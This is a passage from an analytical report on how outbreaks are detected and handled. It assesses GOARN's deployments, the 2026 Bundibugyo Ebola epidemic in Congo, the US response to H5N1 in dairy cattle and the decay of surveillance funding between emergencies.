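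The laboratory work is GOARN's clearest success, though hospitals that isolated patients and governments that quarantined contacts did more to end the epidemic. SARS also showed that the network depended on being invited. A WHO team with GOARN experts waited in Beijing for permission to visit Guangdong, where the disease had begun, and got there only in early April, more than four months after the first known case. WHO's early review of the epidemic reported a shortage of expert staff.

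GOARN's largest operation was its response to the West African Ebola epidemic, to which it sent roughly 900 people. The first went to Guinea soon after the government notified WHO in March 2014. Cases there fell in the spring, some foreign teams went home in May, and the epidemic then grew far beyond what the remaining teams could handle. GOARN supplied epidemiologists, laboratory staff and infection control specialists, but MSF, national health workers and teams sent by foreign governments treated most of the patients. Recruitment was slow, partly because few aircraft could evacuate an infected volunteer.

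An independent panel concluded in 2015 that WHO lacked the capacity and organisational culture for a full emergency response. WHO then created a contingency fund and a single emergencies programme. The panel mainly criticised WHO and its member states, which had left a network of borrowed specialists to do work that needed thousands of staff.

COVID-19 led to 89 missions connected with the Western Pacific between 2020 and 2023, only 11 more than SARS, which infected about 8,100 people worldwide. Experts stayed much longer than usual, in one case 191 days in Papua New Guinea. GOARN members also helped countries use Go.Data, contact-tracing software that WHO had developed with them, and this was useful when people couldn't travel. The main reviews of the pandemic focused on WHO and governments, with little about GOARN.

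GOARN's role in mpox is the hardest to assess. WHO lists the disease among the emergencies the network has tackled but doesn't say how many experts the network sent. In 2022 most cases were in Europe and the Americas, where health services had their own specialists. The 2024 epidemic hit Congo and its neighbours, and the main complaint was about vaccines. Extra epidemiologists couldn't have made up for the delays. WHO formally approved the leading vaccine 30 days after declaring an emergency, and Congo did not begin vaccinating until October.

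### When every member needs its own staff

GOARN works because outbreaks usually happen in a few places at a time. A laboratory in Melbourne can lend a virologist to Fiji when Melbourne has no outbreak of its own. In a pandemic, both places need the virologist at the same time.

Suppose 300 institutions can each spare two people in a normal year. If three countries ask for help, GOARN can send 200 people to each. If a pandemic leads nine in ten institutions to keep their staff, and 100 countries ask for help, GOARN has 60 people for all of them. A larger network would help only a little, because most new members would also need their staff during a pandemic.

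In 2020 closed borders and quarantine made this worse, and some of the countries that lent the most experts, including Australia, had especially strict rules. Experts can advise remotely when they can't travel, but that doesn't make more of them available.

In the Ebola epidemic of 2026, by contrast, nearly all the patients were in one country, so most of GOARN's members had no outbreak of their own to deal with.

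### Ebola in 2026

The epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo probably began months before anyone recognised it. Wikipedia's *2026 Ebola epidemic* reports that Tedros thought it might have started as early as January and that, according to models, the virus crossed from animals to people in January or February. *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* finds that the virus spread undetected in people for several weeks between early April and early May.

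In a Health Policy Watch column, *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026), Mukesh Kapila argues that the deaths of four health workers within four days should have pointed to Ebola at once. Malaria and typhoid are common in Ituri, but they mostly kill patients rather than the people caring for them. Congo declared the outbreak on 15 May, ten days after WHO received an alert about the deaths.

WHO sent 11.5 tonnes of supplies within 72 hours of Congo's declaration of the outbreak and, with the health ministry, deployed more than 35 experts and first responders (WHO, 2026). allAfrica's *The Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Shows Why Preparedness Cannot Wait* reports that WHO had 22 international staff in the field early in the response and released $3.9 million from its contingency fund. At that point health workers in Bunia, the provincial capital, were following only 11 percent of known contacts.

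African leaders first agreed on a response plan of about $319 million (Africa CDC and WHO, *Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Continental Preparedness and Response Plan*, 2026). By the launch on 5 June, the amount sought had risen to $518 million (WHO, 2026). A month after the declaration, *Ebola in DR Congo* (Silveiro, 2026) still described the expanded response as insufficient.

Most of the growth came afterwards. The table shows confirmed cases in Congo. The counts are WHO's, except for the September figures, which come from *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*.

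| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths | New cases a day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 515 | 91 | – |
| 23 August | 5,584 | 2,680 | 65 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 | 74 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 68 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 62 |

On 17 November Tedros cited more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026), slightly below WHO's full count for that day. The low share of deaths in June is misleading because officials were still investigating many earlier deaths. The epidemic has grown at a fairly steady pace since August and has not clearly begun to decline. WHO most recently reported active transmission in 44 health zones, the districts of Congo's health service.

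It is the second-largest Ebola epidemic recorded, after the West African one. It passed the death toll of the 2018–2020 Congolese epidemic within about 100 days.

### Cases in other countries

Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026) lists confirmed cases in four other countries up to mid-November. Uganda had 20, of whom 15 were infected before they arrived and five caught the virus from them. Two of the 20 died. WHO reported in June that about 70 percent of the patients in Uganda were Congolese people who had come for medical care. Africa CDC and WHO marked the end of the Ugandan outbreak on 27 August.

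France had one case, a health worker who returned from a humanitarian mission in June and infected nobody. In October a Kenyan man who lived in Congo travelled by road to Kampala and flew to Nairobi, where he died two days later. Kenya found nine cases, including his, and two deaths. Nigeria's only case was a Swiss diplomat's wife, who fell ill in October after a trip to Uganda.

The Nigerian case is a little worrying because Uganda had reported no new cases for months and investigators had not found the source of the patient's infection. She might have caught it from someone in Uganda whose infection had not been recognised. But neither Kenya nor Nigeria had reported another case by mid-November, and both had begun the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over.

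### Why the epidemic grew so large

Common explanations are a test that missed the virus, aid cuts, insecurity, mistrust and a slow response. They concern different stages of the epidemic, so several can be true at once.

There is solid evidence that the laboratory in Bunia used a test designed for the Zaire species of Ebola, while the laboratory in Kinshasa used one that detects the whole family of related viruses. The wrong test probably caused a delay of days rather than weeks. It can't explain why health workers didn't suspect Ebola in April, or why the epidemic kept growing once they had the right test.

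Aid cuts are a plausible cause of the late detection. In 2025, the US government ended about 83 percent of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, including some that had supported disease surveillance in eastern Congo. In Mongabay's *People kept dying* (2026), Macky Mbavugha of the International Rescue Committee says the cuts severely weakened surveillance and the emergency response. He works close to the problem, but aid organisations have an interest in blaming the cuts.

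Mirugwe (2026), in *The cost of blind spots*, makes the fullest case that the cuts delayed detection, but calls the evidence circumstantial because nobody has published which laboratories, staff or surveillance work the cuts stopped in the affected zones. Mirugwe compares the delay with outbreaks in Africa from 2017 to 2019, when the median time to detection was eight days and the middle half of outbreaks took between two and 28 days. If the 2026 outbreak began in February, the delay was well outside that range. Measured from the first known patient on 24 April, confirmation took 21 days, which is slow but within the range.

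Insecurity has obstructed the work. WHO describes armed clashes, attacks on health facilities and restrictions on movement, which can keep teams from reaching the contacts they need to follow. How much insecurity has contributed to the epidemic is less clear. Kapila cites research on the 2018–2020 epidemic in which violence had no significant short-term link with how fast Ebola spread, and only a modest one over the whole outbreak. He found that public data can't separate the causes of the 2026 epidemic, but thought the case for blaming underfunded health systems was stronger than the case for blaming conflict.

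Uganda stopped the virus with standard methods and without a licensed vaccine, which supports the view that local conditions mattered more than anything special about the virus. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the committee praised the country's rapid control. But Uganda was watching for imported cases from mid-May, whereas Congo discovered an epidemic that was already well established, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of peace.

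Measurements of the response itself are more informative. Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease*, compared it with the targets that experience suggests are necessary to end an Ebola outbreak:

| Measure | Target | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts identified per patient | At least 20 | 10.6 |
| Contact tracing completed each day | Over 95% | 82% |
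| New patients who were already known contacts | Over 90% | 15–20% (July) |
| Validated alerts followed by an Ebola test | Over 90% | 72% |
| Confirmed deaths outside Ebola treatment units | 0% | 59% |
| Affected health zones with a safe burial team | 100% | 49% |

The third row matters most. If only one new patient in five was on a contact list, health workers could have followed everyone on the lists and still missed the other four. The 82 percent in the second row therefore makes contact tracing look much better than it was.

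By late August, laboratories and beds were no longer the main national shortage. The number of testing laboratories had risen from two to 22, according to WHO's *Weekly External Situation Report 15* (2026). They could handle more than 3,000 samples a day but received 400 to 500. About 65 percent of treatment beds were in use, although some units in Ituri were full and the province of Haut-Uélé had no standard Ebola treatment centre. WHO concluded that adding capacity was not consistently reducing transmission.

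Mistrust is one reason patients didn't reach those beds. Some families refused to allow safe burials, sampling of the dead or disinfection of their homes. In the three weeks before 17 November, 452 of 720 deaths occurred outside treatment centres (WHO), a slightly larger share than in August. Mistrust may not explain all of these deaths, since Kabasele and colleagues also mention too little treatment capacity and untraced chains of infection, and WHO reports a shortage of ambulances.

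Good evidence suggests that the response was too small at the start. Responders followed only 11 percent of contacts in Bunia, so infected people could pass on the virus before anyone visited them. By late August, more than three months after the declaration, WHO had delivered only 42 percent of its emergency supplies by value. Faster help would probably have saved many lives, but nobody can say how many, because some of the same obstacles would have slowed a larger team.

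Some work moved quickly. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine against Bundibugyo virus on 24 July, 68 days after WHO declared the emergency. In August an international group allocated 70,000 doses of the existing Ebola vaccine, 20,000 for a trial and the rest for health and frontline workers. That vaccine is licensed only against the Zaire species, and nobody yet knows whether it protects people against Bundibugyo.

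### What GOARN can take credit for

The same August report lists GOARN among the organisations that supplied experts, laboratory support and logistics, but doesn't give the number of people deployed through it. Even an exact number would measure only the network's activity because, as with emergency declarations, we can't observe how the same outbreak would have gone without the network's help. The network also tends to send the most people to the worst outbreaks, so a simple comparison between outbreaks could make its help look harmful.

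GOARN's contribution is easiest to establish when its experts do something specific that the country couldn't have done in time. Linking the SARS laboratories meets that test fairly well, as would setting up the only working laboratory in a district. The claim that GOARN helped to end an outbreak is much harder to support, because local staff, charities and changes in people's behaviour also contributed.

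A better evaluation would compare requests that GOARN filled quickly with similar requests it filled late or not at all. It could measure how long test results took or what share of contacts health workers followed before and after an expert arrived. Urgent requests probably get filled first, which could skew the results, but this comparison would still be more useful than a running total of missions.

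Training may contribute more than the missions do. Mike Ryan, who went to Gulu in 2000 and later ran WHO's emergencies programme, returned to Uganda for another Ebola outbreak in early 2025 and was impressed by how strong the national teams had become. GOARN's partners helped train such teams, but so did the Ugandan government and foreign donors, and the country also learned from several outbreaks in between.

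WHO now treats GOARN as one part of the Global Health Emergency Corps, which it began to build after COVID-19. Under this plan, each country trains its own emergency workforce, the leaders of these workforces get to know one another, and countries lend staff when one of them is overwhelmed. WHO says GOARN has already moved from sending large numbers of people in every field to filling particular gaps.

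This is a sensible answer to a pandemic, since a country with its own trained staff doesn't depend on neighbours who need theirs. It costs more, because governments have to pay people between emergencies, and the poorest countries are the least able to. Skilled staff are also not enough. Congo had dealt with 16 earlier Ebola outbreaks, more than any other country, and its national laboratory identified the virus within two days of the field investigation. By then 246 people were suspected of having the disease, and many of their contacts lived where health teams could not safely go.

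## Dividing responsibility between agencies: H5N1 bird flu in US dairy cattle

Unlike eastern Congo in 2026, the United States in early 2024 had no armed conflict, and it had plenty of laboratories, veterinarians and epidemiologists. Yet H5N1 bird flu probably spread among its dairy cows for more than four months before anyone identified it. Another eight months passed before the government began testing the country's milk systematically.

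Part of the explanation is that the virus was in animals, food and people at the same time, and a different agency was responsible for each.

### Who was responsible for what

The Congressional Research Service's *Avian Influenza (Bird Flu) in the United States* (2025) describes what each federal agency does about the virus. With the states and farms added, the division looks roughly like this:

| Who | Responsible for | Main limit |
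|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture (USDA) | Animal health, including movement of livestock between states | Relied on farmers to report sick cows |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Safety of milk, dairy products and animal feed | No charge of the cows themselves |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Tracking human infections and advising state health departments | Normally needs a state's invitation to investigate there |
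| State agriculture and health departments | Farm visits, quarantines and monitoring of workers | Staff and rules differ between states |
| Farm owners | Calling a vet, allowing tests, naming exposed workers | Bear much of the cost of a positive result |

Separating these roles makes sense, since an expert on cattle disease has no reason to run a clinic. But a single farm could need all of them. Suppose a man who milks sick cows wakes up with red, sore eyes. The state veterinarian can test the cows but not the man. The health department can test him if he agrees, but first it has to learn about him, usually from his employer. The FDA can test a carton of milk from the supermarket, but the test won't show which farm the virus came from.

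In May 2024 the health news site STAT interviewed more than 20 former officials and independent experts for *USDA, FDA turf battles hamper responses to outbreaks like H5N1 bird flu*. Many feared that the old split between USDA and the FDA would hamper the response. They spoke only weeks into the outbreak, so this was an informed prediction rather than a finding.

### How long the virus spread before anyone acted

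A flu virus picks up small genetic changes at a fairly steady rate, so researchers can compare samples and estimate when the viruses last shared an ancestor. Nguyen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergence and interstate spread of highly pathogenic avian influenza A(H5N1)*, using viruses from 26 dairy farms in eight states and six poultry sites in three states. The gene they used for dating changes at about one position every five weeks.

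All the cattle viruses belonged to one lineage, which points to a single crossing from wild birds. The best estimate is that their common ancestor dates to 10 November 2023, with a plausible range from 4 October 2023 to 22 January 2024, though the crossing could have happened a little earlier. Farm records also showed that cows with no visible illness were moved from an infected Texas herd to Michigan and Ohio, and from Kansas to South Dakota.

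Veterinarians began to notice cows eating less and giving less milk in late January. In early March some of them called a colleague, Kay Russo. Wild birds around the dairies were dying of H5N1, so Russo suggested testing the cattle for it, according to *A veterinary virapalooza*, a summary of talks by virologists.

The table counts the weeks from 10 November 2023 to each step.

| Date | Step | Weeks |
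|---|---|---|
| Late January 2024 | Vets notice sick cows | 11 |
| 20 March | A laboratory finds influenza in milk from a Texas dairy | 19 |
| 25 March | USDA confirms H5N1 | 19 |
| 1 April | CDC announces the infection of a Texas dairy worker | 20 |
| 21 April | USDA publishes raw genetic data | 23 |
| 24 April | USDA orders tests before cows cross state lines | 24 |
| 25 April | FDA reports traces of virus in a fifth of retail milk samples | 24 |
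| 10 May | USDA offers compensation for lost milk | 26 |
| 6 December | USDA orders national milk testing | 56 |

H5N1 had plausibly been in dairy cattle for 9 to 25 weeks when USDA confirmed it. The eight-week gap between the first sick cows and the confirmation is more certain.

It would be harsh to blame any agency for the whole of that first delay. Influenza in cattle was so rare that few vets would have thought of it, and many other illnesses also make cows eat less. But Nguyen and colleagues, many of whom work for USDA, say the long undetected spread suggests a lack of surveillance in animals that aren't the usual hosts.

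The delays after 25 March are harder to excuse because everyone knew by then what to look for. The order on interstate movement took another 30 days and came into force five days after that. National milk testing took 37 weeks to start.

### What supermarket milk revealed

The FDA tested milk mainly to check that it was safe. None of the positive samples contained live virus, because pasteurisation had destroyed it. But the traces of virus that remained also showed that far more cows were infected than farmers had reported.

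For *Retail Milk Monitoring of Influenza A(H5N1) in Dairy Cattle, United States, 2024–2025*, Tarbuck, Franks and colleagues (2026) bought 168 different cartons of milk from shops in 13 states between 13 April and 3 May 2024. They found viral genetic material in 61 of them, or 36 percent. When they started, farmers and laboratories had reported only 29 infected herds, less than 0.1 percent of the national total.

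These two percentages measure different things. A carton mixes milk from many farms, so one infected herd can make thousands of cartons test positive. If a share p of herds is infected and each carton contains milk from n herds chosen at random, then:

share of positive cartons = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each carton held milk from 20 herds, 36 percent of cartons would test positive with only about 2.2 percent of herds infected. That infection rate is still more than 20 times the reported share. The true national figure was probably lower, because the researchers bought much of their milk in affected areas. Texas and Kansas supplied 48 of the cartons and 39 of the positives.

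Cartons from five states that had reported no infected herds also tested positive. That doesn't prove all five had infected cows, because Tarbuck and colleagues classified milk by where it was processed, and raw milk can cross state lines first.

A repeat survey the following winter tested 477 milk samples from 25 states, and this time the results largely matched the reported infections. Only 33 samples tested positive, all from plants in California, which had reported 225 infected herds in December alone.

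Tarbuck and colleagues credit the federal orders. The orders probably improved detection, but the national milk programme had started only three weeks before the second survey, so it can't have done much to reduce infections by then. The researchers acknowledge that immunity among recovered cows may also have helped.

### Owners who lost by testing

In the first month, testing depended largely on farmers requesting it. A farmer who called the vet risked a quarantine and damage to the farm's reputation, and gained little, because most cows recovered without a diagnosis. Governments that fear trade bans have a similar reason not to report an outbreak.

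Poultry farmers already received compensation when officials culled their flocks. Dairy farmers had no comparable payment for lost milk until 10 May, according to Think Global Health's *Course Correcting the U.S. Response to Bird Flu*. USDA then made $98 million available for lost milk, testing and farm hygiene. RFD-TV's *USDA announces assistance for dairy producers with HPAI-infected operations* reports that farms could get help with protective gear only if they joined a CDC workplace study. The condition was a sensible way to get the CDC onto farms, but it also gave wary owners a reason to turn down the gear.

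The new payments came late. In June, they had not yet significantly improved participation, and states were still struggling to get farmers to cooperate, according to Axios' *U.S. faces mounting criticism over bird flu response* (2024).

The April order made testing mandatory, but only for milking cows that crossed a state line. Inspectors tested up to 30 animals per shipment. If one was positive, the shipment stopped and the herd went into quarantine for 30 days. Even with a perfect test, if a farmer shipped 200 cows and two were infected, the chance that a random sample of 30 would miss both is (170 ÷ 200) × (169 ÷ 199), or about 72 percent.

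*A mathematical model of H5N1 influenza transmission in US dairy cattle* (Rawson, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2025) estimated the order's effect by simulating the epidemic 20,000 times among 9.3 million cows in almost 36,000 herds. For the week of 2 December 2024, the model gave an average of 121 newly reported outbreaks with the order, 151 without it, and 93 if USDA had started four weeks earlier and tested up to 100 cows per shipment. The epidemic kept growing in all three scenarios.

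The ranges around those averages are wide (15 to 518 outbreaks for the order as it was), and some of the model's results are odd. It predicted about 1,000 reported outbreaks in Ohio by December 2024, when the state had reported one. Rawson and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to under-reporting. But none of the 25 cartons from Ohio plants in the winter milk survey tested positive, and an epidemic that size would probably have produced some positives unless nearly all of those herds had already recovered. The more modest conclusion, that testing shipments alone couldn't stop the virus, seems much more reliable.

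### Workers who stayed away from officials

Officials found infected workers mainly by asking exposed people to report symptoms. In Michigan, 306 people had been exposed on 23 farms by late May 2024, according to *Health Monitoring, Testing, and Case Identification Among Persons Exposed to Influenza A(H5N1)*. Three of the farms didn't supply a list of names. At eight others, officials monitored workers through a contact at the farm, so a worker who felt ill might have to tell the employer first. Twenty people reported symptoms and were tested.

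Blood tests show whether someone has had an infection, even a mild one. *Serologic Evidence of Recent Infection with Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5) Virus* (Mellis, Coyle and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on 115 workers from affected dairies in Michigan and Colorado that summer. Eight, or 7 percent, had antibodies to the virus. All eight had milked cows or cleaned the milking parlour, and only four remembered being ill.

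If the same 7 percent applied to the 306 people in Michigan, about 21 of them would have caught the virus. Michigan confirmed two cases in dairy workers in all of 2024. The comparison is rough, because the people who gave blood were volunteers and may not have been typical. A smaller survey, covered in *Estimates of epidemiological parameters for H5N1 influenza in humans*, found antibodies in two of 14 people. After its own survey, the CDC began recommending tests for highly exposed workers without symptoms.

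Many dairy workers are immigrants, some without legal status, and a positive test can mean days without pay, so they have good reasons to avoid anyone from the government. *New bird flu cases appear in dairy herds* (Hassanein, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the union United Farm Workers said that immigration enforcement was keeping workers in Washington State away from health services and that officials were undercounting cases. The union campaigns on immigration, so it isn't neutral, but the antibody results make an undercount likely.

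Colorado officials did better in July 2024, when they sent multilingual teams to two infected poultry farms instead of waiting for a call. The teams screened 663 workers who were killing the birds. *Cluster of Influenza A(H5) Cases Associated with Poultry Exposure at Two Facilities* reports that 109 had symptoms and agreed to a test, and nine had the virus. These workers had heavier exposure than most dairy workers, so case numbers for the two groups can't be compared directly.

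### Data that arrived late or incomplete

USDA's laboratory held most of the virus samples from cattle, while the CDC, the states and university researchers needed to know how the virus was changing. Four weeks after the confirmation, USDA published raw genetic data but left out exactly where and when it had collected each sample. A CNN article cited in *USDA questioned about H5N1 information sharing* (Clayton, 2024) reported researchers' complaints that the release "isn't very useful and is anything but transparent".

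Raw sequencing data consists of millions of short fragments that someone must assemble into a genome. USDA's assembled genomes appeared an average of 41 days after the fragments, according to *Nextstrain automates real-time phylogenetic analysis of open data*. A laboratory at Scripps Research in California wrote software to assemble the fragments and released the results for free. The gap closed quickly only because outsiders happened to have the skill and time to do this work.

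There was another gap in the reporting of movement tests. Laboratories had to report positive results to USDA, but Rawson and colleagues found that shipment test results didn't reach health authorities. Without the negative results as well, nobody could calculate the share of shipments that were infected, which would have been one of the best available measures of the epidemic.

County and state case counts can still disagree. James (2026), in *First US bird flu death in a year*, noticed that on 3 November 2026 Yakima County, in Washington State, listed three human cases while the state's table listed one. The cause was probably a slow update, but a doctor who checked only the state's table would have underestimated the local risk.

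### An agency that promotes what it regulates

USDA protects animal health and promotes American farm products at home and abroad. In *How Bureaucratic Infighting, Dairy Industry Lobbying Have Worsened H5N1 Bird Flu Outbreak*, Miller calls this an inherent conflict of interest and describes a clash between USDA and the White House's pandemic office. Miller once worked for the FDA and dates the outbreak a year too early, so I would not rely heavily on this account alone.

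The conflict of interest is real, but it can't explain everything. USDA promotes chicken and eggs too, yet it monitors poultry closely and has infected flocks killed. H5N1 kills most chickens within days, so a farmer can hardly hide it, and foreign buyers want proof that poultry is healthy. Most infected cows recover, and milk sales continued throughout the outbreak. An agency's role in promoting an industry seems to do the most harm when that industry benefits from not knowing about a problem.

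Infection in dairy herds also imposed costs on poultry farmers. According to DTN (2025), Annette Jones, California's state veterinarian, told Congress in July 2025 that infected dairy herds had passed the virus directly to poultry in 12 of the 17 affected states. A dairy farmer who avoided a test saved the cost of a quarantine, but a neighbouring poultry farmer might lose the whole flock as a result. Jones said the whole bird flu outbreak had cost USDA almost $2 billion. She wanted USDA to vaccinate dairy cattle well before poultry, whereas its $1 billion plan of February 2025 had concentrated on poultry and egg prices.

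### The agencies' defence and the auditors' findings

USDA's animal health service has called its bird flu surveillance the strongest in the world. The Congressional Research Service quotes this claim alongside calls for more monitoring. USDA also maintains that the April 2024 order helped limit spread to new states. The model by Rawson and colleagues gives that some support, though it suggests the effect was small.

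The health department's response included a joint team of four of its agencies, which worked with USDA, and $101 million in new funding, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *USDA, HHS announce new actions to reduce impact, spread of H5N1*. The CDC wanted more human testing than it got. Its principal deputy director, Nirav Shah, told Axios in June 2024 that the agency would like to "pull every lever possible".

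The agencies' best defence is that pasteurised milk stayed safe and nobody has found the virus spreading from person to person in the United States. That outcome was partly luck, because no agency controlled how the virus would change while it spread unnoticed.

*Avian Influenza*, a 2017 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that USDA had acted to reduce the risk after earlier poultry outbreaks but had no plan to evaluate whether its measures worked. In spring 2025 GAO brought together 18 experts on surveillance of new diseases. Their suggestions included closer collaboration between agencies and better data, according to CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS*. Neither report audits the dairy response, so they don't show how much of the delay came from poor coordination.

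### Testing milk without waiting for volunteers

Every dairy farm has to sell its milk, and the milk passes through a small number of processing plants. So under the national programme of December 2024, officials sample the large tanks at these plants, where milk from many farms has mixed. If a sample is positive, they test the supplying farms' own tanks until they find the infected herd. As with sewage testing, nobody has to feel ill or decide to come forward.

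If 40 farms supply a plant, one sample of their combined milk can clear them all for that day, and officials need to sample each farm only if it tests positive. The order also requires farms and plants to provide samples on request, so an owner can no longer avoid a test result by not calling the vet.

The programme soon found a second type of H5N1, called D1.1, which voluntary testing would probably have missed. USDA confirmed it in Nevada cows on 31 January 2025. It had crossed from wild birds separately, and another crossing followed in Arizona. In December 2025 milk testing found a fourth crossing, in Dodge County, Wisconsin. The cows there were not visibly ill and gave as much milk as usual, according to *Isolation and characterization of a clade 2.3.4.4b genotype D1.1 H5N1 virus*, although the infection was already several weeks old.

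Rawson and colleagues had named Arizona and Wisconsin as the states most likely to have the next outbreaks. Both states did have outbreaks, but these infections came from birds, while the model had simulated spread through cattle shipments.

Milk testing can also provide evidence that a state is free of the virus. By February 2026, Wisconsin had tested more than 36,000 samples from nearly all its licensed dairies, according to the state agriculture department's *Update on Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI)*. Massachusetts tested every dairy farm monthly and found no virus (*Establishing Methods to Monitor Influenza (A)H5N1 Virus in Dairy Cattle Milk*). In Ontario, researchers tested 117 retail milk samples in 2024 and all were negative. Canada then set up routine testing (*Screening of retail milk in Ontario for the presence of influenza A*).

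### Washington State, autumn 2026

Washington State had done more than 7,000 tests in two years without finding an infected cow, according to a state notice quoted in Avian Flu Diary's *WSDA* (2026). On 8 October 2026, officials confirmed the virus in two herds in Yakima County. They found it because the cows were ill, not through milk testing.

By 5 November the virus had reached 43 of the roughly 60 herds in the two affected counties, according to *Current U.S. H5N1 Dairy Outbreak Review*, a blog on livestock disease (Hogvet51, 2026). A virus that can infect most of an area's herds within a month can easily spread widely between tests that are weeks apart.

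USDA's genetic analysis indicated that the virus had come from Idaho, probably with cattle. Idaho had 66 infected herds in 2026, more than any other state, but reported no new ones between early September and November. The virus was therefore probably circulating there undetected, and an infected animal seems to have passed the checks on interstate movement. Farmers also move heifers and other cows that aren't giving milk, and milk tests can't detect the virus in those animals.

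Between 16 October and 4 November, the United States notified WHO of three infected dairy workers in Yakima County, one of whom died. WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) describes the death as the first reported after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. It was the third American death from bird flu since 2024. WHO still rates the risk as low for the general public and low to moderate for people who work with infected animals.

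Oregon and Indiana also found their first infected herds that autumn, which brought the total to 22 states. Hassanein reports at least 146 infections in 2026 and more than 1,200 since the outbreak began, evidently counting herds rather than single cows. *A longitudinal study of influenza A viral detection* gives a total of 1,088 herds in early March, so the epidemic had slowed greatly before it picked up again. People have caught the virus from dairy cattle at least 45 times, counting 41 cases up to August 2025 (*H5N1 Clade 2.3.4.4b*), the three in Washington and one in Oregon in November.

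*Can H5N1 avian influenza in dairy cattle be contained in the US?* (2026) reports that researchers had largely given up hope of eradicating the virus by January 2026. State agriculture officials have not given up, and on 6 November they asked USDA to prepare emergency vaccination of dairy cows, warning that the virus could otherwise become permanent in cattle. Several vaccines were in field trials or awaiting approval.

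### Who should own a shared threat

USDA dealt with cows, the FDA with milk and the CDC with people. No agency neglected a duty that was clearly its own for the whole of 2024, but nobody was responsible for the total risk, including the chance that the virus would adapt to humans on a farm that none of the agencies had visited. Authorities that deal with AI have similar gaps between their responsibilities.

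Merging the agencies would be slow and would not change farmers' incentives. An advance agreement on what each agency must do when another reports a finding would be more useful. For example, a positive test from a farm's milk tank could automatically trigger a visit by a health team, compensation, and release of the virus's genome with the date and state of collection. In 2024, officials had to negotiate most of these steps after the virus had spread.

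Someone must also have the authority to settle disputes, since agencies that share responsibility for a threat can easily all fail to act on it. In January 2025 the CDC, USDA and the Department of the Interior published a joint plan for diseases shared by people and animals, which led to a coordination unit. The Congressional Research Service describes the unit as a platform for exchanging information and coordinating work. That would help with late data, but it wouldn't give anyone the authority to order a reluctant agency to test a herd.

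If USDA leads the response, it may give too much weight to farm income, and if the CDC leads, farmers may cooperate even less. One answer is to let USDA run the work on farms while a body that doesn't promote an industry decides how much testing is enough.

Dairy workers would be hard to reach even if the agencies divided responsibility well. Officials can test a herd's milk without the owner's cooperation, but they can usually find an infected worker only if that worker is willing to talk to them.

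## Keeping a network funded, staffed and tested between emergencies

A health department can send a multilingual team to an infected farm only if it still employs that team when the outbreak begins. Governments tend to hire such staff after an emergency and let them go in the quiet years that follow, a pattern health officials call the cycle of panic and neglect.

### Why permanent watches decay

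Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic is 2 percent a year. A minister who cuts the surveillance budget has a 92 percent chance of finishing a four-year term without one. The savings come at once, and a successor will probably face the consequences. If the minister keeps the budget and the service stops several outbreaks early, few people will notice the epidemics it prevented.

Elections seem to strengthen this temptation. In a 2009 study, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal disaster spending. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved an estimated $15 in later damage.

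Countries also benefit from a network whether or not they help pay for it. Suppose that each year a network costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion in losses, spread evenly over 100 countries. Together the countries gain ten times what the network costs, but each gains only $10 million, so none would fund it alone, and each would rather let the others pay.

Spending on preparedness tends to rise after a crisis and then fall. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress raised the main federal grant for state and local health preparedness from under $100 million to about $940 million. By 2020, when COVID-19 arrived, the grant had fallen to $675 million, about half its 2002 value after inflation.

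The funding cycle after Ebola was shorter. In December 2014 Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money, some of which paid for the CDC to help other countries detect outbreaks. In early 2018, with that money running out, the CDC planned to cut this work from 49 countries to 10. Congress then added to the agency's regular budget, which reduced the cuts.

The fall was steeper after COVID-19. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimates that international health aid dropped from about $80 billion in 2021 to $39 billion in 2025. That total covers far more than outbreaks, and much of the latest drop came from an American decision to cut foreign aid, so forgetfulness explains only part of the decline. Some decline after an emergency is also sensible, since countries can stop buying vaccines for a pandemic that has ended. But cuts do harm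 when they reduce the staff who watch for the next outbreak.

### Canada's missing alerts

GPHIN, Canada's news-scanning service, stopped issuing alerts in May 2019, although it still had analysts and a budget. The Public Health Agency of Canada had begun requiring senior managers to approve each alert. In July 2020 *The Globe and Mail* reported that managers had seen little use in watching for foreign outbreaks during a quiet period and had moved analysts to domestic subjects such as vaping.

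The alerts resumed within weeks of the article, and in September the health minister ordered an independent review. The panel's final report, published in July 2021, made 36 recommendations, including clearer procedures for issuing alerts.

The missing alerts probably made little difference to Canadian officials, who heard about the Wuhan pneumonia from the analysts anyway. Foreign subscribers lost more, because GPHIN warned them through the alerts. Checking only the budget would not have revealed this problem.

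### A day from losing the CVE contract

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE board that MITRE's contract to run the programme would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that existing records would stay online but MITRE would add no new ones. People close to the programme said earlier funding decisions had also been left until the last minute.

CISA extended the CVE contract by 11 months, hours before it ran out, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, the agency later denied that money had been the problem, blamed "a contract administration issue" and pointed out that the service never stopped. That may be accurate, but a hospital that needs new vulnerability records would have been no better off if paperwork, rather than a lack of money, had stopped them.

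The CVE program's funding was small for something that so many security tools depend on, although nobody outside seems to know the exact amount. KrebsOnSecurity found an award of about $40 million for the previous year. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* puts the contract, which also covers related work, at $57.8 million. CyberScoop's *Behind the struggle for control of the CVE program* reports estimates of $25 million and $60 million a year.

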